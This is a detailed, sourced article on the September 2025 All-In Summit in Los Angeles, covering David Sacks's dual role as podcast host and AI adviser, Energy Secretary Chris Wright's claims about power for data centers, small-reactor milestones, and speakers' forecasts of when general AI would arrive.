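# The All-In Summit of September 2025 in Los Angeles

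## The All-In Summit and David Sacks's double role

The All-In Summit is the yearly conference of All-In, an American podcast on business, technology and politics. Four investors host the show. Jason Calacanis, an entrepreneur and early-stage investor, usually leads the conversation. Chamath Palihapitiya, who helped build Facebook in its early years, runs the investment firm Social Capital. David Friedberg heads The Production Board, a holding company for food, farming and life-science businesses. David Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, then founded the workplace network Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. The four began recording in March 2020, and by 2026 the show had more than a million subscribers on YouTube.

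From January 2025 to March 2026, Sacks also served as President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, a post the press shortened to "AI czar". He was therefore helping to make AI policy when he asked about it on stage at the September 2025 summit.

The first summit took place in Miami Beach in May 2022, with about 700 people in the hall of the New World Symphony. The next two, in September 2023 and September 2024, filled Royce Hall at UCLA. The 2024 summit drew 1,950 people at $7,500 each, or about $14.6 million if everyone paid full price. Elon Musk spoke at all three. JD Vance appeared in 2024, when he was running for vice president.

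### The 2025 edition

The fourth summit ran from 7 to 9 September 2025, again in Los Angeles. All-In (2025) announced on its event page that it was turning the Shrine Auditorium and Expo Hall into "a sprawling campus" of stages, food and meeting areas. Some later accounts wrongly put the event at Royce Hall, probably because it had been the venue for the previous two years. All-In Predictions (2025), an anonymous site that grades forecasts made on the podcast, found two other event listings that also name the Shrine.

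People had to apply for a ticket, which again cost about $7,500. The organisers described the selection as competitive and set aside scholarship passes for people early in their careers who could not afford the full price. But All-In's *Group Sales* offered automatic approval to the staff of any firm that bought ten or more tickets, and put the firm's logo on the guest photo backdrop.

Sponsors covered part of the summit's costs. In an August 2025 episode, transcribed in Speak AI's *AI Bubble Pops, Zuck Freezes Hiring, Newsom's 2028 Surge, Russia/Ukraine Endgame*, Friedberg said the event would be "very expensive to put on", and he and Calacanis thanked the sponsors. Solana, a blockchain network, was providing an open bar on the Sunday. OKX, a crypto exchange, and Google Cloud were returning as sponsors, and Google Cloud was offering $350,000 in computing credits for start-ups. Athletic Brewing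 paid for the scholarships. Solana and OKX both worked in crypto, one of the two fields on which Sacks advised the president, and Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko was also a speaker. The evening events included a takeover of the Universal Studios theme park, a poker tournament and a party with the DJ Diplo.

Calacanis told listeners that 8 and 9 September would be the main days. The transcripts of the sessions, together with a dated recording of Tulsi Gabbard's remarks, give this outline:

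| Day | On stage |
|---|---|
| Sunday 7 September | Opening day, with the sponsored open bar |
| Monday 8 September | Chris Wright, energy secretary; Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence; Tucker Carlson, broadcaster; Mark Cuban, investor; Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind |
| Tuesday 9 September | Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; Elon Musk |
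| Exact day uncertain | Adena Friedman (Nasdaq); Vlad Tenev (Robinhood); Dara Khosrowshahi (Uber); Joe Tsai (Alibaba); Neal Mohan (YouTube) |

All-In put the sessions on YouTube one at a time over more than a month, so a video's date often differs from the day of the conversation. Summify's *All-In Podcast*, an index of the channel, dates Wright's video to 8 September, the day he spoke, but Hassabis's to 12 September, Gabbard's to 15 September, Schmidt's to 24 September, and Tsai's and Mohan's to 8 October. Some lists of the 2025 speakers include Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. That looks like a mistake, because the channel released no session with him in the weeks after the event, and VoiceRank, a site that catalogues recorded talks, lists one by him under the 2024 summit.

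AI came up in many of the conversations, but the programme also covered other subjects. At the end of September, All-In (2025) released sessions in its podcast feed with the property developer Rick Caruso on the Los Angeles wildfires, Eli Lilly's chief executive Dave Ricks on weight-loss drugs, and the astrophysicist Alex Filippenko on the James Webb Space Telescope. The AI discussions focused on a few subjects. Wright talked about electricity for data centers, and Schmidt and Karp spoke about competition with China. Hassabis and others discussed how close the field was to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

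### Press coverage and protest

The fullest press account is Zoë Bernard's Vanity Fair article of 25 September 2025, "First, All-In Red-Pilled the Billionaires. Now They're Coming for Everyone Else". Bernard called the gathering a "fever-dream capitalist bacchanal" and described guests moving between theme-park parties, VIP lounges and constant fundraising pitches. She focused mainly on politics, writing that the hosts had gone from criticising Trump to allying themselves with his movement over several hundred episodes, and that the summit had become a place to display that alliance. Guests told her that the show had made conservative views socially acceptable in Silicon Valley.

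Those guests had paid thousands of dollars to attend, so their testimony is better evidence of what admirers credit the podcast with than of any effect on the wider industry. The description of the hosts' politics is better documented, at least in Sacks's case. He gave nearly $70,000 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, moderated the online launch of Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign in 2023, and in June 2024 held a fundraiser at his San Francisco home that brought in about $12 million for Trump. In Spokane Public Radio's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026), a critic of Sacks traced the same shift through the podcast, saying that Sacks began to call himself a populist and took up trade deals, mass immigration and free speech, subjects he had not raised before. The critic interpreted his choice of subjects as an effort to align himself with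 Trump's supporters.

Other journalists had noticed the show's political influence before the summit. In 2023, Nitish Pahwa argued in Slate that the hosts often relied on familiar conservative talking points. In July 2025, Katherine Sayre and Isabella Simonetti reported in The Wall Street Journal that Silicon Valley's favourite podcast was "now hot in Washington too".

The guest list was more politically varied than this coverage might suggest. Cuban had campaigned for Kamala Harris in 2024, and in October 2025 the channel published interviews with Democrats Ro Khanna and Pete Buttigieg. Karp's appearance at the summit drew a protest. His company, which sells data-analysis software to the military and immigration authorities, had been a regular target of demonstrations that year.

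### The Washington summit and the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks before the Los Angeles summit, All-In and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, co-hosted a half-day meeting in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". Trump used it to present his administration's AI policy, the AI Action Plan. According to *Winning the AI Race*, the New York Stock Exchange's page of interviews from the day, this was his first major speech on AI since returning to office.

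Sharon Goldman's Fortune article *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) described a government announcement in the form of a live podcast, with white chairs, American flags, patriotic music and videos of giant data centers, before an audience of several hundred. Sacks, his three co-hosts and the founders of the forum went through the plan and interviewed Vice President Vance, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, and the heads of the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. Sacks opened by saying that the consequences of losing the AI race would be "unthinkable". Friedberg, who held no government post, told the audience that AI was not destroying jobs and blamed the media for suggesting otherwise.

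All-In (2025) published the recordings in its podcast feed within a day and thanked the New York Stock Exchange and Visa as partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick each had a session, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum shared one with Wright. Trump's speech fills the first 54 minutes of the last recording. He then signed three executive orders, on faster permits for data centers, exports of American AI systems, and political neutrality in the models the government buys. When Calacanis announced Wright for the September summit, he called the coming conversation "part two".

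The plan is 28 pages long and contains more than 90 recommendations. Trump had commissioned it in January, after revoking President Biden's executive order on AI safety. According to Goldman, Sacks and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, produced it over the following six months. Sacks described three pillars: faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. In practice this meant loosening federal and state rules that the administration thought were slowing the industry, building more data centers, and increasing the power supply for them.

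Two parts of the plan are relevant to what speakers later argued about in Los Angeles. First, the administration wanted to help American companies export AI technology to approved countries while limiting China's access. The main tool for limiting access is export controls, the US rules on which AI chips companies may sell to foreign buyers, especially Chinese ones. Second, the plan encouraged open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it on their own machines, whether or not its maker publishes the training data. A closed model is available only through its maker's service.

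### Sacks's post and the conflict-of-interest dispute

Trump named Sacks to the new post on 5 December 2024 and also made him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Sacks told the Washington audience that he had not expected to enter government until Trump came on the podcast.

Sacks served as a special government employee, a category US law created for experts the government wants part-time. They may work at most 130 days a year, with or without pay, and may keep outside jobs. Sacks therefore needed no Senate confirmation, did not have to disclose his finances publicly as fully as a cabinet secretary does, and could stay at Craft Ventures and on the podcast. On stage in Los Angeles, one of the hosts called himself an "unpaid part-time advisor to the government". The machine-made transcript does not name the speaker, but the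 description fits only Sacks.

Critics objected to this arrangement from the start. Craft invests in technology companies, including the defense start-up Anduril, and Sacks was now helping to write rules that could raise or lower the value of such companies. The federal conflict-of-interest statute forbids government employees, including special government employees, to take part in particular matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver. Before Sacks took office, he and Craft sold the cryptocurrencies they held directly, but he kept stakes in crypto start-ups. The White House gave him a waiver for crypto in March 2025 and later one for AI.

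The August episode of the podcast gives a small example of how Sacks's roles overlapped. AI stocks had just fallen by about a tenth, and Calacanis asked Sacks what his firm was seeing in the market, but said he did not know Sacks's current status there. Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, answered as an investor would. He called the drop "a healthy correction", according to Speak AI's transcript, and said the boom was continuing. Nothing in this was secret or improper on its face, but a listener could not tell whether Sacks was speaking as a venture capitalist with money in the sector or as an official who knew what the government planned to do for it.

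The dispute reached its height after the summit. On 30 November 2025, The New York Times reported in an investigation that Sacks held 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in AI-linked companies that his policies could help. It also reported that All-In had asked possible sponsors of the Washington meeting for $1 million each, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had intervened to stop the podcast from being the only host.

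Sacks dismissed the article as a "nothing burger", a string of anecdotes that did not support its headline, and his lawyers wrote to the newspaper to complain. His spokeswoman called the story of a conflict of interest false and said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. A White House spokeswoman said he had dealt with any potential conflicts and praised his value to the president's technology agenda. The podcast also took up the matter in an early December episode, which Video Highlight's *Full Episodes* lists with "Sacks vs New York Times" in its title.

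Neither side's best evidence fully rebuts the other's. The count of 449 holdings measures Sacks's exposure but does not identify a decision he made to raise the value of any of them. In 2025 so many software companies advertised some use of AI that almost any technology investor would have had a long list. The waivers resolve the legal question but leave the wider one open. They came from the White House that wanted his services, and they rest on a judgment that his remaining stakes were too small to sway him. Outsiders could not easily check that judgment while he was exempt from full public disclosure.

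Sacks's double role also created a difficulty for the summit beyond money. When Wright and Gabbard appeared, Sacks was one of the four hosts, but he worked for the same president as they did and had helped write the policy that Wright was there to discuss. The other three hosts were free to press harder, but their business depended on senior officials continuing to accept their invitations.

Sacks left the adviser's post on 26 March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the science and technology council, alongside Kratsios. He remains a general partner at Craft, which opened an office in Austin when he moved to Texas in December 2025, and he still co-hosts the podcast.

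## Energy Secretary Chris Wright on power for data centers

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, spoke at the summit on 8 September 2025. Before joining the cabinet, he ran Liberty Energy, an oilfield company that specialises in fracking, and sat on the board of Oklo, a nuclear start-up. The hosts spent most of the half hour on solar panels, coal and climate change. Then David Sacks, Wright's colleague in the administration, said that data centers would need at least dozens of gigawatts of new power over the next several years. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) He asked where the power would come from and how the government would keep the added demand from raising household rates. Speak's machine-made transcript, *Energy Secretary Chris Wright on the Future of American Energy*, numbers the speakers instead of naming them, but they address one another often enough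 to identify them.

Wright called supplying power to data centers "a huge challenge" that would keep getting worse. He wanted to start with natural gas, which he considered the cheapest and fastest source, though he admitted that turbines were in short supply. He proposed letting existing gas turbines run for more hours a year than their environmental permits allow, and running backup generators at data centers and elsewhere when demand was highest. He also offered developers land at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, with quick permits and help getting power, and said the offer had drawn 300 responses.

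### Why a grid with spare capacity runs short

Wright said the American grid has slack capacity "98% of the time". But grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Planners still have to build for peak demand, the highest load of the year, even though it lasts only a few hours.

A region with 100 gigawatts of dependable capacity might have an average load of 60 gigawatts and a peak of 97. If it added 10 gigawatts of data centers that run day and night, it would have 30 gigawatts to spare on an average day. At the peak, however, demand would reach 107 gigawatts, and the operator would have to cut off some customers. How much the region must build therefore depends on demand during the peak 2% of the year, about 175 hours.

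Research supports Wright on this. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that the existing American power system could take on about 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption when supply is tightest. This first estimate leaves out transmission bottlenecks and depends on data centers agreeing to cut back or run on their own generators.

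By the same reasoning, some of Wright's remedies are better than others. Backup generators fit the problem well because they add supply in the few hours when it is tight. Allowing gas turbines to run for more hours would help less. Owners of "peaker" plants, which run only when demand is high, already save their limited hours for the peak, so extra hours would mostly add electricity when, by Wright's account, there is plenty. The extra hours would help more if data centers made tight supply much more common. New gas plants help at any hour, but by late 2025 turbine makers were quoting delivery dates near the end of the decade.

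Wright has since put the generator idea to use, in a narrower form than he described on stage. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026) announced a one-week emergency order for PJM, the company that runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM could call on backup generators only as a last resort, just before or during the most severe level of grid emergency, when rolling blackouts are imminent or under way. The department estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation was sitting unused nationwide. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported another order in October that allowed large customers to be moved onto backup power if necessary. Both orders treat the generators as a safeguard against blackouts rather than a resource to use every year to make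 room for new data centers.

The department has used the same emergency powers to stop old power plants from closing. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes the policy, estimates that this costs about $550 million a year (Howland, 2026, *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*). Howland also found that some of the plants had run when supplies were tight and may have made the grid more reliable. A federal appeals court threw out one order for a Michigan coal plant, ruling that the department had exceeded its authority, but the department issued a seventh order for the same plant in November 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*). The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping it open.

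### The argument over wind and solar

Wright also based his case against wind and solar on peak demand. He described a winter evening when people come home and turn up the heating. The sun has set, and the high-pressure system that brings the cold also stills the wind. Around Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he said, wind, solar and batteries supplied only 2 to 3% of the power in the east at peak demand. The rest had to come from dispatchable power, meaning plants that operators can turn up or down as needed. He called a source that adds nothing at the peak "just a parasite". If dispatchable plants can carry the whole load on the worst evening, he argued, they can carry it on every other day too, and wind and solar only add transmission lines and complications.

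This is a fair description of solar on a January night, but it goes too far as a general rule. PJM's demand peaks in summer, as the department noted in its July order, and solar panels still produce power for much of a summer afternoon. PJM also rates how much each kind of plant can be relied on when supplies are tight. For its 2025/26 capacity auction, it credited onshore wind with about 35% of its nominal capacity, solar panels that track the sun with 14%, and a simple gas turbine with 62%. The gas rating is well below 100% because gas plants fail too, often in the cold. Wright cited the Texas blackout of February 2021, which killed more than 200 people, to show what happens when power runs out on a freezing night. Federal investigators found that 58% of the generating units that failed in that storm were gas-fired.

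His second argument compared the federal wind subsidy with the fuel that wind power saves. When the wind picks up, a gas plant turns down and saves fuel worth about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in Texas, or 3 to 4 cents in New England. He said the government pays the wind producer 4 cents. The tax credit was about 3 cents in 2025, though it was worth as much to a company as nearly 4 cents of ordinary taxable income. So in Texas the subsidy does exceed the value of the fuel saved, but his comparison leaves out the value of cleaner air and lower emissions. The subsidy also does little to explain rising electricity bills, because taxpayers, not electricity customers, fund it, and if anything it lets wind farms sell power for less.

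Jason Calacanis, the host who pushed hardest, asked what China understood that Wright did not. He said China had installed two to three times as much solar per person as the United States in 2024 and had 33 nuclear plants under construction. He told Wright, "It seems like you're looking backwards and China's looking forward." His solar figure was a little high. China installed just under twice as much per person that year, and about seven times as much in total, according to installation data. Wright replied that China was also building coal plants on a huge scale, that wind and solar were still a very small part of its energy, and that much of its solar industry existed to supply other countries.

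Both men could find support in the data because they were measuring different things. Wind and solar produced about 18% of China's electricity in 2024, according to the research group Ember, but about 4% of its total energy, which includes petrol, heating fuel and the coal burned in steelworks. Wright also switched between the two measures. He was about right in saying that gas, nuclear, coal and hydropower made up 83% of American electricity, but he did not say that wind and solar supplied nearly all the rest, about 17%, and had overtaken coal. For the world, he used total energy and correctly said that wind and solar were "a little less than 3%" of it, although their share of the world's electricity was 15%.

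Wright offered to bet that solar would still supply less than 10% of global energy in fifty years, and said Elon Musk had it "completely wrong". He argued partly that electricity delivers only a fifth of the energy people use, so even a planet wrapped in solar panels would get the other four fifths from other sources. But electric cars and heat pumps are already raising electricity's share. Solar supplied about 1.3% of the world's energy in 2024. Reaching 10% of today's total in fifty years would take roughly eightfold growth, or about 4% a year. If total energy use grows by 1% a year, solar would need to grow by a little over 5% a year. Its output grew by 29% in 2024. Wright could still win if growth soon stalls because solar already meets demand in sunny hours and storage stays expensive.

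Chamath Palihapitiya said he agreed with Wright but described a rather different future. He considered energy a matter of national security. He argued that China lacks natural resources, so it invests in every form of energy to avoid depending on anyone, and that the United States should do the same. (China is short of oil and gas, but it mines about half the world's coal.) He also called American utilities broken. He said customers pay heavily for delivery however cheaply a company makes electricity, so millions of homeowners with their own solar panels and batteries would eventually make up the country's largest utility. Palihapitiya told the audience that he invests in solar and storage, and he welcomed the end of subsidies because it would drive out weaker competitors.

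David Friedberg asked what the administration thought about atmospheric carbon, and pointed out that methane leaks can cancel out the climate advantage of gas. Wright did not address the leaks. He accepted that burning fossil fuels had raised carbon dioxide levels by 50% and contributed to some warming, but said climate change was not close to being one of the world's top ten problems. He ranked it below the two to three million deaths a year that he attributed to cooking and heating with wood indoors. He said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, projected that climate change would reduce income per person by between 0.2% and a few percent by 2100. That resembles a range in the panel's 2014 report, but in its 2022 report the panel said that published estimates varied too widely to support a reliable range.

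### What has pushed up electricity bills

Wright told Sacks that retail electricity prices rose 25% during the Biden administration, and he blamed the increase mostly on the spread of wind and solar. The figure is right for households, but overall consumer prices rose about 21% over the same four years, so most of the increase was ordinary inflation.

The best research on the causes comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which is part of Wright's department. In 2025 Ryan Wiser and colleagues there compared price changes across the states between 2019 and 2024. They found that the main pressures on prices were spending on poles and wires, repairs after storms and wildfires, and swings in the price of natural gas, the fuel Wright wants more of. Renewables did raise prices in some places, mainly where states had strict purchase requirements or paid generously for power from rooftop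 panels. Wright's complaint about mandates in Colorado, his former home state, therefore has some basis. But large wind and solar farms built outside such mandates had no clear effect on prices.

Their finding on demand bears directly on Sacks's question. Inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall in the states where electricity use grew fastest, because the fixed costs of the grid were spread over more sales. But new demand raises prices when capacity runs short, as it has in PJM. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available at peak demand, and the price rose about ninefold in the auction covering June 2025 to May 2026. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost, or 63%, to existing and expected data centers. Households across the region pay part of that, even if they don't live near a data center.

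The average U.S. household electricity price rose from about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to a little over 17 cents in 2025. In December 2025, consumer electricity prices were up 6.7% from a year earlier, more than twice the general inflation rate. Trump had promised during his campaign to halve energy prices within 12 to 18 months.

### Friedberg's nuclear arithmetic

Nuclear power came up first in the interview, and Palihapitiya immediately dismissed it as too small to matter. Friedberg disagreed. He said enriched uranium costs about $4,000 a kilogram, and a one-gigawatt plant uses $12,000 of it a day to generate $3 million to $4 million worth of electricity. He asked why, then, nuclear power takes so long and costs billions.

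His revenue figure is consistent with a retail price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which includes the cost of delivery. At that price, one gigawatt for 24 hours, or 24 million kilowatt-hours, comes to $3.6 million. A power plant selling at a wholesale price of 4 cents would take in about $1 million.

Friedberg's fuel figure of $12,000 is too low by a factor of about twenty. At $4,000 a kilogram, it buys 3 kilograms. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a one-gigawatt plant has to produce 3 gigawatts of heat. Each kilogram of modern fuel yields 45 to 50 megawatt-days of heat before operators replace it, so the plant uses 60 to 67 kilograms a day. Friedberg probably counted only the atoms that split, which weigh about 3 kilograms a day, but the owner also has to buy the rest of the uranium in the fuel.

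| Per day, one-gigawatt plant | Friedberg's figures | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium used | 3 kg (implied) | 60 to 67 kg |
| Fuel cost at $4,000 per kg | $12,000 | $240,000 to $270,000 |
| Value of the electricity | $3 to 4 million (retail) | About $1 million (wholesale) |

A weaker version of his point holds. At Wright's figure of 2 cents of gas per kilowatt-hour in Texas, a gas plant would burn $480,000 of fuel to produce the same power, so uranium costs about half as much as cheap gas. Construction is what makes nuclear power expensive. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts. At an 8% return, the capital for one gigawatt costs roughly $3.5 million a day, far more than the plant's wholesale revenue.

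Wright blamed nuclear construction costs on fear. People cannot see radiation, he said, so governments made permits slow and forced builders to over-engineer everything, while China was "just more rational". That explains part of the difference, but China also builds the same few designs repeatedly, with cheap state finance and crews that move from one site to the next. Looser permits alone would not give American builders those advantages.

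### The reactors of July 2026

Wright predicted that new small modular reactors, which are low-output reactors meant to be built largely in factories, would be critical by 4 July 2026, and he thought the government would beat that date. A reactor becomes critical when it sustains a chain reaction, which happens before it supplies any electricity.

He was right about the date. Trump's executive order of May 2025 had asked for three reactors, and four made it:

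- Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, in early June
- Valar Atomics' Ward 250, later in June, after a military aircraft had flown the reactor to Utah
- Deployable Energy's Unity, late on 30 June according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026)
- Aalo Atomics' test reactor, at 20 minutes past midnight on 4 July

Patel (2026), in *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, reported that a fifth pilot reactor reached criticality in Texas in August. It belongs to Oklo, the start-up whose board Wright used to sit on, and was the first on private land.

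On stage, Calacanis asked whether Wright really meant an operational reactor by July. Wright said the reactor would not sell power to the grid but would be "demonstrating it can sell electricity". Four reactors met the deadline, but none had done that by then. All four ran at "zero power", with a chain reaction too weak to produce useful heat. Building new reactor designs this quickly is still an achievement. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in under eight months, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026).

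The next step is to generate electricity. Patel (2026) reported in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* that Antares's Mark-1, which is designed to do this, was still going through the department's review in late October. Aalo plans to run a data center in Idaho from a 10-megawatt reactor in 2027. Sacks asked about dozens of gigawatts, and each gigawatt would take 100 reactors of that size. Experts interviewed for *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) said small reactors could still be years from supplying a meaningful amount of power.

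### Data centers on federal land

The 300 responses Wright mentioned did not commit anyone to build anything. He called the document they answered a request for proposals, but the department had published it in April 2025 as a request for information. The department asked for proposals only after the summit, and has since shifted its attention from the laboratories to old uranium enrichment plants.

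The Department of Energy has changed its plans for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, home to one of the best-known national laboratories. In October 2025 it invited proposals for two sites there, and it received some. By August 2026 it was turning them down for the time being to concentrate on leases at the former enrichment plants in Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

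The Ohio project, near Piketon, is the larger. Japanese-owned SB Energy is the developer, and OpenAI is to be the tenant. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter, put the contracted capacity at about 8 gigawatts, arriving in phases from 2028 to 2032. The plans include private as well as federal land, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). On 18 November 2026, Pike County (2026) published draft terms for up to 17 buildings, each exempt from property tax for 15 years in return for payments totaling $1.5 billion. The county was still asking for public comments before signing a final agreement.

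The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) described a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah with more than $100 billion in private funding. NextEra Energy plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for it. Gas comes first, as Wright said it would, but the plan also includes a very large amount of battery storage, which he had played down on stage. The department expects construction to finish in 2031. At a third site, Savannah River in South Carolina, the government chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

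None of these campuses was running by early December 2026. When Wright described the land offer at the summit, Calacanis concluded that it "will not impact consumers' electrical costs", and Wright did not confirm or correct this before the conversation moved on. Paducah's backers now make a similar promise. They say the site will have more generation and storage than it needs and will send the surplus to the regional grid. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement.

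## How near general AI was said to be

Three guests at the summit predicted when very capable AI would arrive. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke on 8 September 2025, and Eric Schmidt and Elon Musk spoke on 9 September. Their predictions ranged from 2026 to 2035, partly because they were forecasting different things.

| Whose view | What would arrive | Time given | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
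| Hassabis | AGI that performs at PhD level in every field and has new ideas | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| The "San Francisco narrative", as Schmidt described it | Superintelligent "savants" in single fields | About 3 years | About 2028 |
| Schmidt | The same savants | 6 or 7 years | 2031 or 2032 |
| Musk | AI smarter than any one person at anything | "As soon as next year" | 2026 |
| Musk | AI smarter than all people together | About 5 years | 2030 |

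### What Hassabis thought was missing

David Friedberg, who interviewed Hassabis, asked why he disagreed with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, who thought AGI was a few years away. Hassabis replied that some competitors called current models "PhD intelligences". "I think that's a nonsense", he said, according to the speaker-labelled transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He said models had some PhD-level skills, but a general intelligence would have that level of skill in all areas. Chatbots could still make mistakes in high-school maths or simple counting, he said, if someone phrased the question a certain way.

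His complaint about consistency still holds, though the problem has shrunk. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a right answer was required every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. That drop is not surprising, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. But long tasks depend on such streaks. The best models now make most of their mistakes in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

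Some apparent errors also come from faulty tests. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reported that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics mistakes by the models. Leading models had scored as low as 30% on some of these tests, but scores rose as high as 94% after the researchers fixed the flawed questions.

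Hassabis also said that models lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience after training. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, so a user's correction lasts only as long as the software stores it as text and shows it to the model again. In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026).

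He stressed AI's lack of creativity most. AI could "maybe prove something that you give it", he said, but it could not come up with a new conjecture or theory. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat a world champion in 2016 with a move no expert had expected. AlphaGo had found a new strategy, he said, but no AI could invent a game as elegant as Go.

AI has gone far beyond that "maybe" on proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The most in any earlier full year was four.

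People had posed these problems, so the results don't directly answer Hassabis's point about new conjectures. But a hard proof usually needs new ideas, so proving and having ideas are harder to separate than Hassabis suggested. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature. His comments appear in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in Nature.

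Hassabis said that just making models larger might fill all these gaps, but he bet that AGI still needed one or two breakthroughs, which would come "over the next five or so years". When Friedberg asked whether progress was flattening out, Hassabis said DeepMind saw no sign of it internally. He expected part of the answer to come from world models, which learn how physical surroundings behave. DeepMind's Genie 3, trained mostly on video, generates a scene that a user can walk around in and keeps it consistent for a minute or two. The mistakes in visual perception that Kelly and colleagues found suggest he was right to look to world models.

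Friedberg also asked whether more efficient models would reduce the demand for energy. Hassabis said that models had become 10 or even 100 times more efficient in two years for the same performance. One method is distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large one and offer users the small one. Google needs cheap models because it shows AI answers to billions of people. Demand had not fallen, he said, because companies had not yet reached AGI and kept training models and testing new ideas at ever larger scale.

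This explains the energy used to build models, but people also request more answers when they are cheaper. If the energy per answer falls tenfold and people request thirty times as many answers, total consumption triples. Hassabis expected AI to save far more energy than it uses over the next ten years, through better grids, materials and power sources, but he gave no figures.

### Attempts at the 1901 test

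Hassabis proposed testing for the kind of creativity he meant by giving a modern AI system only the knowledge available in 1901 and seeing whether it could come up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. In that theory, light has the same speed for every observer in steady motion, and time and distance depend on how the observer moves. Schmidt described almost the same test the next day, with a cutoff of 1902 and with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a second step. In 2026 Hassabis changed his test to use a 1911 cutoff and general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

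The two versions test different things. By 1901 Hendrik Lorentz and Joseph Larmor had published forms of the central equations of special relativity, but they still believed in an ether, a medium that carried light. Einstein's step was to drop the ether and the idea of a universal time. A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with a large hint about general relativity, because Einstein had published its guiding principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907. The model would still have to find the rest of the theory, which took Einstein another eight years and required a kind of geometry that few physicists knew.

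Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something close to the original version. According to 张, he trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on material from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described experimental results to it and even gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which leads towards general relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it could not develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the physics writing of the period.

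Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1901 does not reliably keep out later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), so researchers have to train a new model on old text. Even then, wrong dates and digitisation errors let in later material. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

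*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check for such leaks, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers first measured how well each model could predict text about an event. Predictions should be worse for events after the model's cutoff, and generally were. A model can pass this check and still have seen some later text, so they also tested whether it could recall each event. A correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests a leak.

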